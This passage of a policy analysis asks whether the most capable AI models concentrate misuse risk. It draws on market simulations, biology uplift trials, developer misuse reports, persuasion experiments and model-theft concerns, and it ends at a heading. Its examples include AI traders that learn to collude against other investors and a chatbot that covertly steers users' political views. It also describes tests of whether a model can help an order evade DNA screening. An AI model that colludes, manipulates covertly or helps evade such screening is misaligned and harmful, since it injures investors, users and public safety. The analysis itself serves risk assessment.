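There is less evidence on whether a better model helps with market manipulation, such as spreading false news to move a price. One experiment suggests that a manipulator may not need a better model if the victims are AI traders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset and told the traders roughly what it was worth. They then added eight comments per round, all claiming that this value was 25 to 30 per cent too high.

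When AI models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. With neutral comments, every trade the models made moved the price towards the true value. With false comments, the share of trades that did so fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Anyone could have written the false comments by hand. But the test was extreme, because the comments all agreed and told the models how to trade. Real manipulators have to compete with honest sources, and face laws against market abuse and exchanges that watch for suspicious trading.

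### Instability

Markets can also become unstable without anyone intending harm, if many traders make the same mistake at once. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain. The remaining behaviour was more similar among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

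Similar errors don't cancel out. If N traders each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Adding more models would therefore remove at most about half of the variance, whereas 100 independent traders would remove 99 per cent of it.

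The link with capability is tentative because it rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, the strongest of which was probably Sonnet 4.6. The simulated markets can't confirm the link either, because each contained copies of just one model alongside the random traders. When the information was accurate, more AI trading brought prices closer to the true value. The weakest of the three models did this best, because it traded most aggressively whenever the price was wrong.

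AI traders might also learn to collude at other investors' expense. Galanis cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which traders that learned by trial and error ended up colluding. Collusion that no person planned would be hard to treat as a crime, even though other investors would lose money much as they would from a deliberate conspiracy.

Regulators could respond to instability by testing how popular models behave together, and exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Keeping criminals away from frontier models would do little to prevent instability, because the traders who cause it may all be acting lawfully. Giving everyone the same frontier model would remove one firm's unfair advantage, but it could make instability worse because more of the market would rely on the same judgement.

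## Does biology reward the most capable model?

An exploit works as soon as it runs, but a plan in biology still has to succeed in a laboratory, where cells take time to grow and one clumsy movement can ruin a week's work. A better model therefore helps most when the user lacks advice, analysis or ideas, and much less when they lack practice or equipment.

How much a more capable model helps in biology depends especially on the user's background. Novices lack basic laboratory skills. Trained scientists have those skills but may be working outside their own speciality. Expert teams attempting something new know their field as well as anyone and need an idea or design that nobody has published. Most of the controlled research is about novices, although the best models probably help trained people more.

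### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues. The table combines scores from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two sources used slightly different test procedures, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

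| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | 5% |
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 alone | 59% |

All three 2026 models score far above the experts, but their scores are nearly the same. With an older version of the test software, Opus 5 scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 56, so which of those two ranks higher depends on the set-up.

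An ordinary model may already give most of the help this test can measure. Zhang and colleagues note that the leading model in an early 2025 study beat 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. If open-weight models lag in biology by about as much as they do on cyber tasks, they passed that level some time ago.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much novices gain from AI on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

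The main result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

AI made no significant difference on one set of tasks, where participants scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without it. The researchers had given all of these participants the key scientific paper, so much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from helping people find the right information. Some model refusals and a mistake in the participants' instructions also affected this result.

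The novices often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. If people waste that much of a model's ability, they may also waste much of what a better model adds. Claude Opus 4, which was stronger than some of the other models available, came out halfway through the study and had no significant effect on the results, but only 11 per cent of participants used it.

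Developers have also tested novices on planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

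Access to Claude raised the scores, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, a decision it called precautionary. Several other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out help is a much weaker finding than showing that novices could succeed. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, a March 2025 post by Anthropic, reported that even the best plan in one of the company's earlier trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

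### Novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public test of whether this help carries over to physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus, using a harmless one. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

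Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. They got further on average in every task, and they outnumbered the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

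Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They had not originally planned this analysis, but it is more informative than the main result. They had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

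The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a smaller, useful one. A smaller laboratory study of ten novices, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), also found no significant difference. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

These trials also compare people using a model with people using only the internet, so they don't measure how much more a frontier model helps than a free one. A trial comparing two models would probably need to be even larger than Active Site's, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model.

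### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The experts who write the questions in a test like the VCT have already noticed what went wrong, picked out the relevant facts and put them in technical language. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to do all that before a model can help, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI thought it less helpful by week eight than in week two, while people who had no access to it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

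Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to keep a sample clean or what healthy cells look like. The novices may also have used the models badly, since 40 per cent never uploaded a picture of their work. But heavier users didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

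Help with one step can also be hard to detect in the final result if another step remains difficult. Suppose that AI raises the chance of growing the cells from 55 to 69 per cent, as in the trial, and that the remaining steps together have a 10 per cent chance of success with or without it. The chance of completing every step then rises from 5.5 to 6.9 per cent. A trial would need several thousand people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

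### Trained scientists

People with training can ask better questions and catch more mistakes, so they can get more out of a model. In an early study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 was associated with a gain in accuracy of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

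Newer models have produced clearer results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a trial of 33 biologists in which those with AI scored 64 per cent on a planning exercise, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable. Because the trial again compared AI with the internet, it doesn't show how much of the gain an ordinary model would have given.

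In September 2026, Anthropic reported on an exercise in defending crops against a fictional engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI models, and had 16 hours to produce a research plan. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were not. The experts' plans scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best non-expert plan beat one of the experts' plans on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model.

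This suggests that a frontier model can make up for much of what a trained biologist doesn't know about a neighbouring field. But five teams is a very small sample, and none worked without AI or with an older model. The model also missed a conflict between parts of the design, which the experts spotted.

The system card gives more direct evidence on how successive frontier models differ. Specialists in biology and chemical defence used Mythos 5.1 to develop harmful scenarios, then rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. These ratings are rough, however, as two chemists thought the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's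 and a third gave it 0.

The user's expertise made a difference. The specialists judged the scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible. When Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who had scientific backgrounds, tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible. The model tended to start with optimistic plans and correct them only when someone objected, so its errors went uncorrected more often when users didn't know what to object to.

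Records of real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research, all involving working scientists. Anthropic doesn't say that any of them intended harm. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safety filters on the stronger models restricted the conversation to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that the scientist got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

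In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The contrast between the two cases fits the idea that better models help trained people a lot. But the two scientists wanted different things, Anthropic itself judged how much the model helped, and a well-written application doesn't show that the experiment would succeed.

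### Expert teams attempting something new

Anthropic asks whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a team that already has the relevant skills would otherwise have to recruit. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to produce the same design however people prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem even when that framing was poor. It also sometimes misdescribed the findings of real papers and presented guesses as firm figures.

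A model can help such a team a great deal without replacing anyone. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it said that without safeguards the model could probably "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about the later model depends heavily on tests run by people. The panels were so small that replacing a few reviewers might have changed the result.

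Anthropic's statements about its models' ability to produce new ideas are hard to reconcile. In June, it called Mythos 5 its first model to consistently produce novel and compelling hypotheses. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of its Opus models about 80 per cent of the time. In September, reviewers found the slightly newer Mythos 5.1 weak at the same kind of work.

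Both findings may be right, because a hypothesis can be much better than a weaker model's and still offer little to a leading expert. The September reviewers also used a version of the model trained to answer everything, which Anthropic suspects was worse at this. The 80 per cent figure is one of the few direct comparisons between a frontier model and the next tier down, and it shows a large difference. But it comes from the company's own staff in a product announcement, and a preferred hypothesis may turn out to be false.

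Leading models also score very differently on scientific work done at a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results from November 2026 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on research tasks they carry out by running programs.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |

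Fable 5.2 scored 22 points more than the previous version, although safeguards may have held the older model back on some tasks. Safeguards lowered Fable 5.2's own score by less than one point, since it scored 75.3 per cent with fewer restrictions. Scores differ far more on this test than on the VCT, as we would expect if a lead in capability matters more for long research tasks than for answering questions. But the test isn't limited to biology, so it isn't conclusive evidence that biology rewards the most capable model.

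### The enzyme dispute

A real discovery would be better evidence than any test that AI helps experts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

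Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

If the agents found the system independently, they did in less than a day what a specialist team had also done, and Anthropic's researchers gained a great deal from them. If people steered the search closely, the discovery is still evidence of uplift to experts, but weaker evidence that a model can supply the idea. If the Copenhagen work influenced the result, the discovery provides little evidence that the model can find something new.

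None of these explanations shows that the work needed a frontier model. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours. A task that divides into so many parts might suit many cheaper models, as the task of reading every file did in AISLE's search for software flaws. But recognising which of the many candidates was interesting might have needed a better model. Nobody has published the same search using an ordinary model.

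In early October, the function of the enzyme system was still unknown. Finding out what it does takes laboratory experiments, so a one-day search may lead to months of work.

### Small models that lead in narrow tasks

Biologists also use models that learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, learns patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and can help predict whether a changed protein will still work. These biological design models can be small and free to download, and they can't hold a conversation or plan a project. Ranking general models by overall ability doesn't measure what these specialized models can do.

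General models have started to beat some specialized models. Anthropic gave its models 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy, and asked which would assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 did better by reasoning alone than a simple application of ESM-2, a well-known protein language model. But Opus 5 slightly beat Mythos 5.1 in two of the test's five versions, in which the models could train their own small model on certain data.

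A frontier model can also build a small model that leads its field. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had worked largely independently on a genomics project for more than a week. It collected data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in different species. The trained model outperformed one 100 times larger that had recently been published in *Science*.

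This makes the lead of frontier models harder to define. Building a specialised tool may take a frontier model, but anyone who has the tool can then use it without one. Frontier models may also matter mainly for their ability to operate existing tools. In another project, Mythos 5 chose and ran existing protein-design tools without human help and produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. Anthropic says the model matched or beat skilled people at this work.

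If performance depends mostly on the specialised tools, a cheaper model operating them may do nearly as well as the most capable one. In November, Anthropic reported scores on a protein-design test of 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 82.6 for Opus 5.5 and 79.1 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, which is more widely available, therefore beat Mythos 5.1, a restricted model that had been at the frontier two months earlier.

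Dyno Therapeutics gave a sequence-design problem to 57 people from the top of the job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1's average attempt beat at least three-quarters of them at designing new sequences and at least nine in ten at predicting how well given sequences would work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos 5.1 on prediction. A team without such a specialist would gain a lot from any of the three models.

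### What a better model can't supply

Biology has several of the bottlenecks that Amodei describes, including the need for practice. Equipment and materials cost money, and some suppliers sell only to established institutions. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Experiments take days or weeks, and repeating a failed one takes just as long.

Active Site's trial left out several of these obstacles. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to join the steps into one project. Even so, about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks. Someone working without this support would face more obstacles, whichever model they used.

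DNA screening is partly a contest, because a capable model might help someone design an order that passes. Anthropic tests for this, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. The company plans to drop the test because it doubts that success would mean a working biological product. The result is therefore weak evidence either way, and the test doesn't cover screeners who use better AI themselves.

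### Why these limits may weaken

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on hands-on skill as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but one case in chemistry doesn't show how many people would succeed in biology.

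Active Site's results give this argument some support. More than half of the internet group grew cells without AI, although this was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA proved much harder, partly because of the models' errors. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could avoid these errors of analysis, so a repeat with 2026 models might find a larger effect, even if the participants were no better at the manual work.

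Better troubleshooting can also save time, because fewer slow experiments fail and need repeating. Automated laboratories and companies that run experiments for a fee go further by replacing the customer's manual work and equipment. The user then needs to specify the work correctly and interpret the results, and a better model could help a lot with both. None of the trials above tested a model combined with these services. The services can also add an obstacle, because their staff can check what a customer is ordering and why.

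### Who gains from the frontier

| User | Where an ordinary model probably does most of the work | Where a frontier model may add more | Evidence on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Finding information, explaining standard methods | Analysing sequences, troubleshooting | Weak: trials compare AI with the internet, and the main ones used 2025 models |
| Trained scientists | Summarising papers, routine data analysis, editing | Planning work outside their speciality | Moderate for a gain over the internet, weak for a gain over an ordinary model |
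| Expert teams | Running established design tools | Choosing hypotheses, building new tools, long computer-based projects | Suggestive, but mostly from one developer's own tests |

The case for a large frontier advantage is weaker in biology than in building software exploits, partly because no one has run a biological equivalent of ExploitBench that compares models while keeping the people and laboratory the same. The most useful missing study would give trained scientists either an ordinary or a frontier model and follow them through real experiments. Trained scientists can benefit more from a better model than novices can, and they already have many of the skills and materials that a model can't provide.

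## Do these gains concentrate the risk of misuse in the most capable models?

If the best model is far ahead at building exploits, and perhaps at planning difficult biology, most of the danger from AI misuse might lie in a few models. The argument goes like this:

1. Some severe harms take abilities that very few people have.
2. Frontier models acquire those abilities before ordinary models do.
3. A few companies decide who can use frontier models.
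4. Controlling access to those models therefore controls most of the danger.

There is good evidence that frontier models acquire some rare abilities first, particularly in exploit development. But the conclusion also depends on three assumptions: that harms requiring rare abilities make up most of the total harm, that someone who can't get a frontier model won't cause the harm another way, and that whoever controls these models won't misuse them or have them stolen.

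### How much harm a better model adds

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

added harm = number of misusers × increase in their success rate × damage per success

The figures below are invented.

| Group | People | Increase in success rate | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 1 point | 1 | 10 |
| Skilled attackers | 10 | 10 points | 100 | 100 |
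| Skilled attackers, lower damage | 10 | 10 points | 5 | 5 |

If each successful attack does 100 units of damage, the ten attackers add ten times as much harm as the thousand fraudsters. If each does 5 units, they add half as much harm as the fraudsters. Victims of fraud can count their losses, but estimates of the damage from an attack that has never happened can easily differ by more than the factor of 20 between these two figures. So two people who agree on what the models can do may still disagree about where most of the risk lies.

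The formula also gives the share of added harm that a perfect restriction on frontier models would prevent. Suppose the fraudsters get their one-point gain from an ordinary model and would get only another tenth of a point from a frontier model. Suppose also that the attackers get one point of their gain from an ordinary model and the other nine from a frontier model. The restriction would then prevent 91 of the 111 units of added harm (82 per cent) at the higher damage figure, and 5.5 of 16 (34 per cent) at the lower one.

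The formula leaves out how often each person tries. If 1,000 fraudsters each make 100 attempts and succeed 1 per cent of the time, they do 1,000 units of damage. If a cheap model lets each of them make 300 attempts at the same success rate, the damage rises to 3,000 units.

### Fraud and propaganda

Much recorded misuse is of this high-volume kind. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented people chatted with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversation going. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make, and used a small model from another company to suggest replies for them to send.

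Claude did the work of a very large staff, but none of the conversations needed much skill. The studio would probably have earned nearly as much with a cheaper model, though a better one might have kept users paying a little longer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that found its targets through advertisements aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist passed them to human workers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The scammers' notes suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI judged that a scam's success depends a good deal on how it reaches people, however much AI it uses.

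The same models can help potential victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. The estimate compares numbers of uses, so it doesn't show how much money scammers gained or potential victims saved.

Propaganda campaigns can now produce far more text than anyone reads. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but most of the articles Anthropic identified got little response from real people. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, those with the widest real audiences used state media. One Russian operator aired Claude's scripts daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

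OpenAI saw a similar pattern on social media. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. Some propagandists hardly need a model to write articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed were copied from elsewhere online.

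### Routine break-ins

Routine break-ins are harder to classify. The attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, but small groups could do more than before. One criminal affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14.

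As of October 2025, OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new abilities. Anthropic's later cases mostly fit that finding, because the AI supplied labour more than new methods. But an ordinary model might not have done as well. The offenders used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and until April 2026 the newest Opus was the most capable model Anthropic had announced. Better models also have a large lead on some tasks, including working through a long attack without help.

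In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had asked for help with writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole group.

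The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year. Better detection may explain part of the rise. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), so AI's help wasn't going mainly to experts.

Guru and colleagues' risk score adds the threat a user poses, the model's contribution and the impact, whereas the formula above multiplies its terms. They chose addition so that someone who builds a dangerous program but hasn't yet attacked anybody still gets a high score. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the score doesn't estimate harm, so a rise in the average doesn't mean that damage has risen by the same amount.

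### Rare abilities in the records

A few cases come closer to the kind of harm the concentration argument is about. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search for zero-days around the clock. The group found several in a major security product, and another line of its research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students weren't complete novices, since one had interned at a security company.

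Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. The exploit only worked for an attacker who already had a valid password, which limited the danger. Google doesn't think the criminals used its Gemini model.

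The espionage case supports the claim that AI can supply rare and dangerous abilities. But the group got those abilities from models Anthropic sold to the public, so restricting only the newest and strongest model wouldn't have stopped the group.

Weapons work still depended heavily on expertise and equipment. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic says its weapons cases involved people who already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. There are few such people, but each success could do a lot of damage, so they resemble the skilled attackers in the table more than the fraudsters.

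Offenders also seem to choose models to suit the task, as other customers do. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android spyware that Google examined, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to operate the victim's phone. Other offenders work hard to get better models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that give them anonymous access to premium versions. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Every attempt failed, but the effort suggests that at least some criminals highly value access to the most capable models.

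### What the records leave out

Most developers see only the misuse of their own products. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company can read the conversation or ban the user. SecurityBrief Asia, describing research that Google published in September 2026, reports that attackers use both commercial and open-weight models. Google can see somewhat more than other developers because it also investigates break-ins at other organisations, which is how it can report an exploit that its own model probably didn't help to build.

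A developer can miss what happens after its model refuses a request. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to OpenAI, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on local machines. OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign went ahead if the user hadn't come back for editing.

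Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, during the period covered by its September report, except for one case of illicit copying. The safeguards may have worked, as they seem to have done when filters kept the flu researcher on weaker models. It's also possible that few offenders had access to the strongest models, that most didn't need them, or that some hid their activity well. The record would look much the same in each case, so we can't tell from it whether frontier models account for most of the risk.

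These reports also don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which were not typical. Bengio and colleagues found that harms such as AI-assisted scams were well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity were limited. So there are no reliable figures for two terms the formula requires, the number of misusers and the damage they do.

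### Persuasion in and out of the laboratory

A model can also be very good at something and still have little effect when people use it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuasiveness isn't the only thing propagandists lack, so this skill may have little effect on its own.

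Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more covert use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 participants. Whenever a particular economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot argued against the participant's view of it without revealing that this was its purpose. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

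The large difference suggests that the setting can matter more than the ability to argue. A topic may rarely come up in ordinary use, and a passing remark is easy to ignore. But the experiment covered only one policy and didn't compare a frontier model with an ordinary one, so it can't rule out that a more capable model would be better at covert persuasion.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a propagandist gets 1,000 people to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. An effect of 21 points would change about 210 minds. A chatbot that covertly influences ten million users by one point would change 100,000. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience that large, whereas the French agency with its 70 fake news sites did not. In this example, the greatest danger comes from whoever runs the service, and keeping outsiders away from the model would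 not reduce it.

### Who holds the frontier

Even if a model is restricted, its developer's staff can still use it, a government may have access to it, and a thief could steal it.

AI companies usually have models that the public can't use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude spend months inside the company before release. Much of that time is spent on testing, which makes the eventual product safer. But if a model speeds up a company's own research, the company also has a reason to keep it private, since selling it would help competitors catch up. Some staff also work with versions without the usual safeguards, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic used in the security and biology tests described earlier.

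An employee who wanted to misuse such a model would therefore have access to the most capable system with the fewest restrictions. The companies' threat reports cover outside users, so they would be unlikely to include such a case, and its absence from them is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

A thief could get the same advantage by copying a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. This is much worse than stealing a customer's password, which the developer can cancel, because the thief could run the copied model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and avoid all monitoring. AI Frontiers adds that a thief who wants to be at the frontier has to steal an unreleased model, so keeping a model secret may make it a more attractive target.

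In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for AI developers, ranging from one that would stop amateur hackers to one that would stop the most capable attackers in the world. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second level. AI Frontiers argues that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security, because the strongest protection is expensive, could slow their work, and would partly benefit their competitors.

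Several breaches have occurred, though none of those described here involved the theft of frontier weights. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about its model designs. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that Google hadn't seen state-backed groups attack frontier models directly, but had seen frequent attempts to copy models by collecting their answers. By September 2026, according to IT Brief Australia, Google was citing thefts of proprietary models from organisations in fields such as healthcare, media and government. These models may be far less capable than frontier models, but the cases show that thieves take models when they can.

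Governments can do great damage even with a modest model, because they have powers that private offenders lack. Anthropic found that someone, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a report on any phone number without a court order. It uses AI models that run on the agency's own premises. Anthropic banned the account, which ended that person's use of Claude but didn't shut down the system.

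A more capable model might make such a system more accurate, but most of the danger comes from the state's access to phone records and its power to arrest people. Refusals by a few American companies are also a limited obstacle to a government with a large staff and its own models, as the campaign against Japan's prime minister suggests.

### What restricting the public changes

Restricting access can still greatly reduce the number of potential misusers. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a model to cause serious harm. If ten million people can use it, about 1,000 of them are potential misusers. If only 2,000 employees and officials can use it, the expected number is 0.2.

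That figure is based on the assumptions that insiders are no more likely than anyone else to misuse the model and could do no more damage with it. Either assumption could be wrong. Vetting may keep out some dangerous people, but spies have a strong reason to seek jobs that give them access to the model. A government that uses a model to suppress its opponents could do thousands of times as much damage as a typical criminal, which would cancel much or all of the reduction.

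Restricting access to the most capable models also increases the advantage of those who keep it. If one company or government can find flaws that nobody else can, it can break into systems whose owners can't check them as thoroughly. As with the trading firms discussed earlier, part of a frontier model's value comes from rivals not having it. Outsiders who can use only weaker models also get less warning of what the strongest ones can do.

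A temporary restriction may be easier to justify than a permanent one. AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", so that security firms can use the new model to find and repair flaws. It also calls for the American government to require more disclosure about internal models and to extend official testing to earlier in development. Such measures would at least let outsiders see what a company's staff can do with these models, which a ban on public use would not do.

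Making a model available to everyone wouldn't necessarily spread power evenly, because running it takes computing resources. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser, they gave it up to 64 helper agents and many hours. A person who could afford to run only one copy could do far less than a company running thousands of copies of the same model.

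## How long does the advantage last, and does it favour attackers or defenders?

Restricting a frontier model can delay misuse but rarely prevent it for good, because ordinary models later gain the same abilities. In computer security they have recently done so within about four to seven months. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they can repair their software in time. Large technology companies often can, but many other organisations probably can't.

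### How an ability spreads

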